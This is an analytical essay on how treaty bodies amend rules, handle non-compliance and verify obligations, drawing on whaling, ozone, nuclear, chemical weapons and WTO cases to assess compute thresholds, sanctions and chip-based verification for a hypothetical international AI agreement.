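In a dispute about whaling, the ICJ made clear how much depends on unanimity. The 1946 whaling convention puts its detailed rules in a schedule, which a commission of member states can amend by a three-quarters majority of votes cast. An amendment does not bind a state that objects to it unless the state withdraws its objection. The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, but Payne (2014) notes in *Australia v. Japan* that Norway and Iceland objected and so are still not bound by it.

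Japan issued permits to kill whales in the Antarctic under an article that exempts scientific research, rather than relying on an objection. Australia sued, and argued that commission resolutions showed the parties understood the exemption to let researchers kill whales only if no other method would work.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission showed the parties' agreement on how to interpret the whaling convention. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of every party, including Japan. Those that passed by consensus only called on states to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible. The court added that members must cooperate with the commission and so should give "due regard" to such recommendations. Japan still lost the case, because the design of its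 programme was not reasonable for its stated scientific aims. It left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

A majority of a treaty's parties cannot bind the others to a new interpretation unless the treaty gives it that power. If the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom declared that a treaty's 10^26 FLOP threshold meant 10^25, China would not have to accept their interpretation.

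Expert bodies may have a little more room to extend an agreement. The International Labour Organization's 1948 convention on freedom of association never mentions strikes, but the organization's supervisory bodies came to read a right to strike into it. Employers' representatives disputed this reading for years. The International Court of Justice (2026) held in May, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right. It found no agreement among the member states, whose views conflicted. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *workers of the world unite and strike*, the judges held that the supervisory bodies' statements were not subsequent practice of the parties but could still receive "great weight" as a supplementary aid in interpreting the convention.

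Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, supports the outcome but thinks the court's reasoning should have been more consistent with state consent. This is a serious worry for an AI agreement, since governments might refuse to create an expert panel if its opinions could later become duties. The court's opinion is also advisory, and it took a court to settle how much the experts' views counted. A technical panel on AI could still influence national judges and regulators, but it could not make a hostile government accept its interpretation of the agreement.

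### Conferences as lawmakers

Negotiators can avoid needing unanimity by writing a lawmaking power into the treaty. Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein's *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements* (2000) examines treaties that do this. Since the early 1970s, most large environmental agreements have created a conference of the parties, a secretariat and some specialist committees. These bodies have their own powers to develop the rules and check that parties follow them, which makes them more than a series of diplomatic meetings, though they are not international organisations in the traditional sense.

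Treaty bodies' powers vary widely. Some conferences of the parties can only make recommendations. Others can change a technical annex, but each party may opt out, much as under the whaling convention. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further by giving outvoted parties no right to opt out.

### Majority decisions on ozone

Under Article 2(9) of the protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already lists. In the current text, from the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the procedure has five steps:

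1. Expert panels assess the science, technology and economics, at least once every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of the parties present and voting. The two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.
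5. The treaty's depositary notifies everyone, and the adjustment normally binds all parties six months later, including those that voted against it.

The original 1987 text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The biggest consumers could therefore block a decision together. In 1990, while negotiators were trying to bring in China and India, the parties replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, which gave developing countries a collective veto and let rich countries keep theirs.

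The procedure produced fast results. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from mid-1998. After the adjustments of 1990 and 1992, they had to stop almost completely by 1996. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that the parties adopted a later set in Vienna on 7 December 1995. Most of these adjustments took effect for all parties eight months later, on 5 August 1996, without any new ratifications.

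The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a government would react to losing a vote on one. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a government that expects to lose has more reason to negotiate a concession than to hold out. It can also leave the protocol on a year's notice, though trade restrictions make that expensive.

An adjustment binds a state internationally, but national law determines how it applies to companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington considered decisions by the parties limiting exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. These were not adjustments under Article 2(9), but the ruling shows the difficulty of giving international decisions domestic effect. The court refused to treat the decisions as law that American judges could enforce, and warned that doing so would raise constitutional doubts about letting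 an international body legislate. Congress had used a safer method in 1990, when it instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the national schedule whenever the protocol adopted a faster one, so that the change would apply to American companies through an American regulation.

### Where the ozone parties must ask again

Article 2(9) covers only substances already on the list. Under a sentence in the 1987 text, decisions on new substances took effect after a two-thirds vote, although the text also referred to the ordinary amendment procedure. The current text omits that sentence. A majority of governments can decide how fast to phase out a listed chemical, but each government decides for itself whether to accept limits on a new one.

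Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals, were a new case. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down through an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Cooling Post's *Global HFC phase-down enters into force* reported that only 65 of the protocol's 197 parties had ratified by that day. China did not join until 2021, and the United States did not join until 2022. In August 2026 Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

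The Kigali Amendment has been a success by treaty standards, but nearly ten years after its adoption some countries still had not ratified it. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if it had to be amended because the danger had shifted from large training runs to something its text did not mention, such as the amount of computation a model uses after training.

### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

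The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, every state without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The standard agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, but for two decades inspectors mostly looked at sites that governments had declared.

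Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place in buildings at a nuclear complex that the IAEA visited regularly.

The agency's 35-state Board of Governors responded first with the powers it already had. In 1992 it reaffirmed that inspectors could request special inspections at undeclared places. It also called on governments to submit the design of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had normally let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Later the agency began taking swabs for traces of enriched uranium at sites its inspectors could already enter. The board could defend these steps as a better use of the existing agreements, which already required safeguards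 on all the material, not only what a government reported.

Other measures needed new consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency wanted information on uranium mines, nuclear research and factories making enrichment equipment, and routine access to places where governments had declared no nuclear material. Its lawyers concluded that the existing agreements did not authorize this. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each government could accept or refuse. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Brazil has long declined. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods, the second of which ended in 2021.

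States did not always follow even the IAEA board's more modest reforms. Iran accepted the early-design rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it would go back to the old one. The IAEA answered that a state could not drop the rule on its own. No court had jurisdiction to decide who was right, so Iran and the agency each kept to their position.

Clause 2 of the example agreement, on inspections, would probably develop in the same way. If inspectors may enter a data centre, a joint board could plausibly let them read power meters or the logs that record which jobs ran on which chips. The board could not send them to a laboratory's offices to question engineers, because the parties agreed only to open their data centres.

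### The UN Charter

The UN Charter is the best example of a treaty that has gained constitutional features without a supranational court. The UN's International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they consent, and it has no general power to review the Security Council's actions.

Some of these features are in the text of the UN Charter. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. An amendment binds every member, even one that voted against it, once two thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The Charter has no exit clause. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 but returned the next year, and the UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation.

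In the 1940s, the UN Security Council began passing resolutions even when a permanent member abstained. The practice came before the ICJ only in 1971, in an advisory opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The judges answered that UN members had generally accepted the practice. By then the Council had worked this way for about twenty-five years, so the judges were confirming a change that others had already made. The change was also easy to accept because each permanent member could still stop a resolution by voting no.

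The Council later moved from handling particular crises to making general rules. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other private actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It has no end date and names no country. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and would not have bound governments that refused to join. Critics, including India and Pakistan, objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the whole world, though Pakistan eventually voted for the resolution. Many governments implemented it slowly or only in part, and the committee that monitors implementation cannot impose penalties.

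The German lawyer Bardo Fassbender made the fullest case for calling all this constitutional in *The United Nations Charter as Constitution of the International Community* (1998). He argued that the Charter has most of the marks of a constitution: a founding moment in 1945, a system of government, rules on membership and amendment, a claim to permanence, and a rank above other treaties. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz had attacked the comparison a year earlier in *The "Federal Analogy" and UN Charter Interpretation*. He saw the Charter as a treaty between governments and argued that reading it like a federal constitution gives UN bodies powers the members never granted. Michael Doyle later took a middle position, finding supranational elements in the Charter but also constant resistance from the states.

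Fassbender is right about the formal features, but the Charter is weak inside national law. In Medellín, the US Supreme Court held that Texas courts did not have to enforce the Charter's duty to obey the ICJ. The European Court of Justice went further in 2008, in a case brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN Security Council had ordered states to freeze his assets as a suspected supporter of terrorism. The court annulled the EU regulation that carried out the order because it gave him no fair chance to contest the accusation, even though Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. The Charter grows over time, reaches beyond what states consented to and is hard to leave, but it lacks direct effect in national law, and its supremacy mostly concerns other treaties.

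The UN Security Council could in principle order every state to license large AI training runs, including states that never joined the example agreement. The United States, China and the United Kingdom could each veto an order that didn't suit them, but so could France and Russia, and Russia is not a party to the agreement. Even if all five agreed to the order, the Council could not realistically enforce it against any of them.

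### An annex for the compute threshold

The Montreal procedure looks like the best model for Clause 1. The parties would move the figure into an annex, and the treaty would keep the stable aim of licensing any run that could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP on the day the treaty took effect. Each year a technical panel would estimate the factor, *E*, by which the computation needed for that capability had fallen since then, and propose a new threshold of 10^26 / *E*. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would drop to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

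The ozone treaty requires six months' notice of a change and another six months before the change takes effect. That year's delay would be too long for an AI agreement because, on these assumptions, the threshold would be three times too high by the time it applied. Three months or less for each stage would be more sensible.

The voting rule is much harder. The parties could follow the 1987 version of the ozone rule and weight each party's vote by its share of the computing capacity that the treaty regulates. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 60 votes, China 20, the EU 12 and the United Kingdom 8.

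| Votes needed out of 100 | Who can block alone | Who can be outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | United States | China, the EU and the UK, even China and the EU together |
| 75 | United States | China alone, or the EU and the UK together |
| 85 | United States and China | The EU or the UK, but not both together |

China would almost certainly refuse the first two versions, because an American government could lower the threshold with British support alone under the 67-vote rule, and with British and European support under the 75-vote rule. China would also object to a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. American export controls limit its access to the best chips, so its laboratories have a strong reason to get more out of less computation, and such a threshold would catch their models in particular.

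If the threshold is 85 votes, China gets a veto and might accept, but then the majority rule no longer binds either of the two countries that matter most. It only prevents the EU or the United Kingdom from blocking a change alone. Weighting votes by capacity also rewards a party for building more of what the treaty restricts.

The United States could block every version, so its objection would be about the Senate's role. Senators would have to approve a treaty whose central number could later change without their consent. Many would call this a blank cheque, and the methyl bromide ruling would give them a legal argument. The EU would probably object least. Its AI Act already lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The British government could accept the annex without much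 difficulty if Parliament let ministers update the figure by regulation.

The parties could make refusal less likely by limiting reductions under the annex. They might allow reductions only down to 10^25 FLOP and require a new ratification for anything lower. Senators would then know the strictest rule they were approving, and Congress could instruct a regulator in advance to apply each new figure within that range, as it did for ozone. At threefold yearly gains, however, the annex would reach that limit in a little over two years.

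All four governments would more readily accept an opt-out like the one in the whaling convention. But the government most likely to use it would be the one whose laboratories were about to exceed the new threshold.

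## Compliance procedures and sanctions without judges

A treaty body can lower a compute threshold, but the change has no effect on a government that ignores it. In the European Communities, judges decided whether a member had broken the rules, and national courts applied the ruling. Other treaties leave these tasks to committees of governments or to the parties themselves. They can offer a violator help, take away its voting rights, cut it off from trade, or approve retaliation by the injured state. Governments have tried all four, with very uneven results.

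### The ozone committee and Russia

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals has an Implementation Committee of ten parties. As Werksman explains in *Compliance and Transition* (1996), the committee takes up a case when one party complains about another, when the treaty's secretariat raises a concern, or when a government reports itself. It looks for an "amicable solution" and sends recommendations to the meeting of all parties. The meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the non-complying party's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

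Russia took on the Soviet Union's ozone obligations while its economy was collapsing. It met its early targets only because industrial output had slumped; few factories had switched to other chemicals. It had to stop producing and using CFCs, with small exceptions, by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 it joined four other eastern European countries in warning that they might miss their targets. The Implementation Committee treated this as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one. Russia was a member of the committee and attended the meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995).

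Russia wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new trade limits. It argued that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses a breach. A court would have had to rule on that argument, but the committee negotiated instead. The committee and Russia could not agree on trade and monitoring, so the committee sent its proposals to the December 1995 meeting without Russia's consent.

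The result, UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrialised parties among the former Soviet republics, which implied that it could not export them to other industrialised countries. The decision also recommended international aid, but made payment depend on Russia resolving any questions about its reports. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that, under the parties' practice, a decision with only one opponent still passed by consensus. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one". Any agreement without a court needs a rule like this, or the accused government can veto the finding against it.

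Russia used 13,955 tonnes of the chemicals in 1996, weighted by how much each damages the ozone layer. The parties recorded this in UNEP's *Decision X/26* in 1998, noted Russia's new deadlines, and warned that they would consider trade measures if Russia missed them. Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. In 2002 the parties confirmed in UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* that Russia had phased out the main chemicals in 2001, and commended its efforts.

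Money was probably the main reason Russia phased out ozone-depleting substances. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, spent about $52 million on the phase-out, according to the World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004). It released the money in stages, as Russia met conditions. Part of the money went into a separate programme of about $27 million that paid seven producers to close. Their output had roughly doubled between 1998 and 2000, and the World Bank thought they would keep selling unless they were paid to stop. They stopped at the end of 2000. Some of the decline in use would have happened anyway, because much of Russia's refrigerator industry had collapsed.

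The parties were more hesitant about trade sanctions because Russia was the main supplier of these chemicals to at least twenty countries. Technical experts warned that cutting those countries off could send buyers to the black market. The procedure therefore relied on payment and fairly mild threats, and it brought Russia into compliance about five years late.

### Syria and the loss of voting rights

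Russia admitted its breach in advance, whereas Syria for years denied using chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared 26 sites, and international inspectors oversaw the destruction of its declared weapons, but the chemical attacks continued.

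Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members restrict a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the United Nations. Referral could be the toughest of these measures because the Security Council can impose sanctions on any state, but any permanent member can veto them. The Council said in 2013 that it would act if Syria did not comply. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that November Russia blocked the renewal of the international team that had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

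In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), none of whom has a veto, voted to create their own investigation team. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Lataminah in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to disclose the weapons and sites involved, declare everything else it still had, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*.

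In April 2021, OPCW members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia and China voted against. AP (2026) reports that the OPCW had never punished a member this way. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but it kept all its duties and could still attend meetings.

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", which seems right. Little changed until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened suspected sites to inspectors. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all the steps demanded in 2020 before regaining its rights. In November 2025, the members relaxed this condition and let the Executive Council decide based on progress. OPCW's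 *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) adds that the change sets no precedent. The Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, when 19 of 26 questions about Syria's weapons were still open.

The case is still open. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Syria asked the OPCW's November conference for a timetable for ending the remaining special measures against it.

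The procedure did not make Assad comply, but it produced an official finding against a government that Russia was protecting, and it gave the next government something to earn back.

### Outcasting

Exclusion from trade can hurt a government far more than losing a vote. In *Outcasting*, the Yale law professors Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the term for enforcement that denies a violator "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They were answering the old complaint that international law is not really law because it has no police. Medieval Iceland had no police either. Its courts declared offenders outlaws, and nobody was then allowed to shelter or feed them. Anyone could also kill an outlaw without penalty, which made the Icelandic version more violent than the modern one. The medieval Church excommunicated people. In a short version of the argument on Opinio Juris, also titled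 *Outcasting* (2011), Hathaway and Shapiro stress that outcasting is much more than shaming and give the WTO as an example.

The Montreal Protocol uses outcasting against countries that never joined. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. When South Korea joined in 1992, it had been expanding its own CFC production, but its manufacturers depended on sales to member countries. Researchers usually credit the trade limits, although one country's decision can't show how much those limits mattered.

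Article 4 exempts a non-party from the trade penalty if the parties find that it fully complies with the controls, so a country can avoid the penalty without joining. It has no legal duty under the treaty, but it loses trade if it doesn't comply. Outcasting can therefore achieve some of the practical effect of binding states without their consent, much faster than customary international law does.

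Limiting trade with non-parties can also make an agreement harder to leave. Werksman thinks the trade limits were one reason Russia stayed in the Montreal Protocol, since a non-party would have lost potentially lucrative sales to developing countries. The parties also had a harsher measure in reserve, a ban on goods made with the controlled chemicals even if they no longer contained any, though they had decided in 1993 that this was not yet feasible.

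### Retaliation with permission

World trade law lets the injured state punish the offender, but only after neutral experts have found a breach and set a limit on the punishment. In 2002, for example, Brazil complained that American cotton subsidies were depressing world prices. A WTO panel largely agreed, and the Appellate Body upheld most of its ruling in 2005. The United States changed some programmes but kept others.

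In August 2009 arbitrators gave Brazil a formula for how much it could retaliate, which came to about $830 million for 2010. If the annual sum was high enough, Brazil could suspend American patents and copyrights as well as raise tariffs. The threat to patents and copyrights was shrewd, because new tariffs would also have hurt Brazilian buyers, and drug and film companies have a lot of influence in Washington. In March 2010 Brazil published a list of 102 American products that would face higher tariffs. Within weeks the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, while for a time it continued to subsidize its own. A further payment of $300 million ended the dispute in 2014.

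Brazil never had to impose the tariffs, but it needed twelve years, and at each stage it relied on a panel, an appeal court or arbitrators to decide what the United States owed. Without such a ruling, a smaller country would have had to accept the breach or start a trade war on its own judgment.

### When the Appellate Body stopped working

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and it has not had three since December 2019. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, arguing that the body exceeded its mandate. According to St. James's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, the rulings the United States objects to include the cotton case.

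WTO members can still bring complaints, and panels can still decide them. A panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But if the loser appeals, the ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over. Because there is nobody to hear the appeal, the ruling is blocked indefinitely, and the winner can't get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". By April 2025, losing governments had appealed 32 panel rulings this way, according to *Appellate Body*, an online encyclopedia entry that cites the WTO. The United States later did the same with a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, which China had challenged.

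Nearly all other members want the WTO's Appellate Body restored. In April 2026 Colombia, speaking for 130 countries, proposed filling the vacancies for the 96th time, and the United States blocked the proposal again, as Third World Network reports. Members brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). They averaged about two dozen a year in the organization's first 25 years. The missing court is probably only one cause of the drop, since governments have also turned to tariffs and security exceptions that they have little interest in litigating.

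Some members built a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promise to take appeals against each other to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counts 26 members at the end of 2023, including the EU and China. Britain joined in 2025, so the United States is now the only one of the example agreement's four parties that doesn't belong. The arrangement has decided few cases, the first of them about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. In July 2025, however, its arbitrators ruled for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. China had agreed in advance to accept such a ruling.

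IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that WTO panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as implicitly authoritative, even though it can no longer hear appeals. Its power to restrain retaliation has weakened more. In 2021 the EU gave itself the right to retaliate without WTO permission when a country loses to it before a panel and then files an appeal that cannot be heard. That response is understandable, but it again lets the injured party decide when to retaliate. In this respect the trading system has moved partly back towards its position before 1995, when any member could block a ruling it disliked.

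### Whether states can't comply or won't

The Russian and Syrian cases fit two rival theories of why states break treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When governments fail, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time large changes take. The Chayeses considered sanctions expensive and hard to organise, so they thought a treaty should rely on reporting, review and assistance. Their view is known as the managerial school.

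George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996) that it often isn't. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States comply almost perfectly with a shallow treaty because it requires little of them. A deep treaty tempts them to cheat, and the greater the temptation, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. This view is known as the enforcement school.

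Compliance rates can't settle the dispute, because both theories predict high ones. To identify the demanding agreements, researchers would need to estimate what each state would have done without the treaty. The managerial school is right if states comply with even those agreements when they face no penalty. The enforcement school is right if breaches become more common as the gain from cheating rises, and rarer when penalties rise too. It would also help to compare violators that received only assistance with violators that faced only threats.

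Cases involving governments rarely allow such clean comparisons. Russia received aid and threats together, so we can't separate their effects. The managerial school can cite Russia's lack of money, while the enforcement school can cite the producers who doubled their output until someone bought them out. The managerial account fits Syria much less well, since neither a shortage of funds nor unclear treaty wording made its air force drop sarin. But Syria faced too weak a penalty for its case to show that stronger penalties would have worked.

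### What 224 evaluations found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt to measure whether treaties work, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman describes for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

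Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Some may have done harm. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed the potential to improve the less effective kinds of treaty.

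Measuring a treaty's effect comes closer to testing the argument of Downs and his co-authors than measuring compliance does, because an effect is a change from what would otherwise have happened. A shallow treaty that everyone obeys should have no effect, and the study found little effect in most fields. Yet it also found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation and shared norms than through longer-term legal processes, which seems closer to the managerial school's view.

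These findings call for caution because researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random, and a government that signs may already have been planning to change. The child labour result is especially doubtful, since every UN member except the United States has joined that convention, leaving almost no countries for comparison. The sample also includes only treaties that someone chose to evaluate and could measure, and the effect of a security treaty that prevented a war would be hard to measure.

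Another weakness of the finding on enforcement is that a comparison across fields can easily credit enforcement with what companies achieved. Trade and finance treaties often have strong enforcement, but they also have exporters and banks that profit from the rules and press their governments to keep them. Human rights treaties usually have neither strong enforcement nor companies with such an interest. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, are suitably careful in telling policymakers that enforcement mechanisms "could" lead to more effective treaties. The study is a reason to include penalties in an AI agreement, but it doesn't show how much they would achieve.

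### Sanctions under the example agreement

The example agreement could borrow much from the ozone committee. Suppose a laboratory reports an incident after 100 hours because it misjudged the incident's seriousness, or a government honestly believes that three linked training runs count separately. A committee could ask for an explanation, clarify the rule and send experts. The Chayeses' approach suits such cases well.

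Lack of means does not explain an unlicensed run at three times the threshold, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can also apply for a licence. If its own government wants to stop the run, it can use ordinary domestic law. Stopping the run is harder when the government approves of it or is carrying it out itself.

The parties would first have to agree that a breach had occurred, assuming they could detect it. Under consensus minus one, the three parties other than the accused would decide. China would probably refuse this rule because the other three are often allied against it. It might accept arbitrators from an agreed list, as it has in trade, but the United States has rejected that model there.

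After such a finding, the other parties could suspend the violator's vote on the compute threshold. This would matter more than Syria's suspension, because a violator that had relied on a veto could no longer stop the others from lowering the threshold. But the violator might ignore the lower threshold too.

The more serious penalties would be forms of outcasting:

| Benefit | Who could withhold it | Who could best do without it |
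|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, the EU, and several places outside the agreement | The United States, and to some extent China |
| Cloud computing | Mainly American companies, and Chinese ones for their own customers | The United States and China |
| AI models | The laboratories that run them, if their governments order it | Anyone with a copy of a model whose weights are public |
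| Markets | All four parties | A military project that sells nothing |

Chips are the most promising product to restrict because so few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Any other country that hosted unlicensed training would soon struggle to expand its data centres if these suppliers refused to sell. The parties could follow the ozone negotiators' example and write trade restrictions into the treaty. These would ban chip exports to any country that doesn't license large training runs, but exempt countries outside the treaty that do. The ban could work well against a small state, and reasonably well against the United Kingdom, which buys most of its advanced chips abroad.

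The ban would need the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, which are not parties. South Korea could join later, but China would be unlikely to sign a treaty with Taiwan, so the Taiwanese government would have to cooperate from outside the treaty. Cutting off a country's chip supply also would not disable the chips it had already bought or delete a model it had already trained.

The threat is weaker against China, partly because the United States has already used much of it. American controls withhold the best chips whether or not China obeys any AI treaty, so China would have little left to lose by breaking one. The United States could reward China for keeping to the agreement by selling it more chips in stages, much as the Global Environment Facility released money to Russia. But many in Congress would strongly object to supplying a rival. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it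 announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech industries need. The next month the two countries suspended their newest export restrictions against each other for a year.

The United States would be the hardest party to punish, because it supplies much of what the others would want to withhold. No other party can cut American laboratories off from American cloud services or chip designs. The EU could halt sales of ASML's machines and spare parts, but that would eventually hurt chip production for everyone, including European buyers. It could also close its market to American laboratories' models. That would reduce the laboratories' revenue, but it would also take the models away from European businesses that rely on them, and Washington could respond with tariffs or by restricting cloud services. The ozone parties hesitated to cut off Russia's exports for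 much the same reason, even though Russia was then poor and needed their money.

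## Verification and rules built into chips and AI systems

The other parties would have to know that a member had carried out an unlicensed training run before they could suspend its vote or cut off its chips. Most treaties separate verification, which is checking whether a party has kept the agreement, from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, leaves any punishment to governments and the UN Security Council. Some engineers hope to combine the two in chips that won't run a forbidden computing job, and some lawyers hope to do so in AI systems that refuse to help with one. Either would apply a treaty rule without a court ruling.

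### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations. Whoever owns or uses a large number of AI chips reports where they are and what they did. An outside verifier then has to establish four facts:

1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
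4. There are no large data centres that nobody declared.

If all four are true, no forbidden large-scale run can have taken place. A gap in any one undermines the rest, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part.

For Clause 1 of the example agreement, the main task is what researchers call compute accounting. The verifier estimates how many operations a site could have performed, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and checks that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run:

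unexplained computation = (chips × operations per chip per second × seconds) − confirmed work

A site with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training), could do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for a little over two thirds of those operations. If the parties lowered the threshold to 10^25, inspectors would have to account for 97%. They would also have to add up the unexplained operations from every site. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve therefore keeps the rule relevant but makes it harder to verify.

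Inspectors can count chips and operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI model will cause harm. This matters little for a fixed threshold on operations, but a panel that lowered the threshold each year would have to judge which models were equally capable, and governments could dispute those judgments indefinitely.

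These measures help least with Clause 3, on reporting incidents. A meter in a data centre can't show that a laboratory hid an accident, so the other parties would depend mostly on people who worked at the laboratory to tell them.

### Finding and counting the chips

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from the factory onwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Chips that companies already own are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But the sites in its catalogue of data centres housed only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI was looking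 only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do considerably better.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), governments could begin inspections at once. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. These inspections would establish where the chips are, but not what they computed, and would take a lot of staff.

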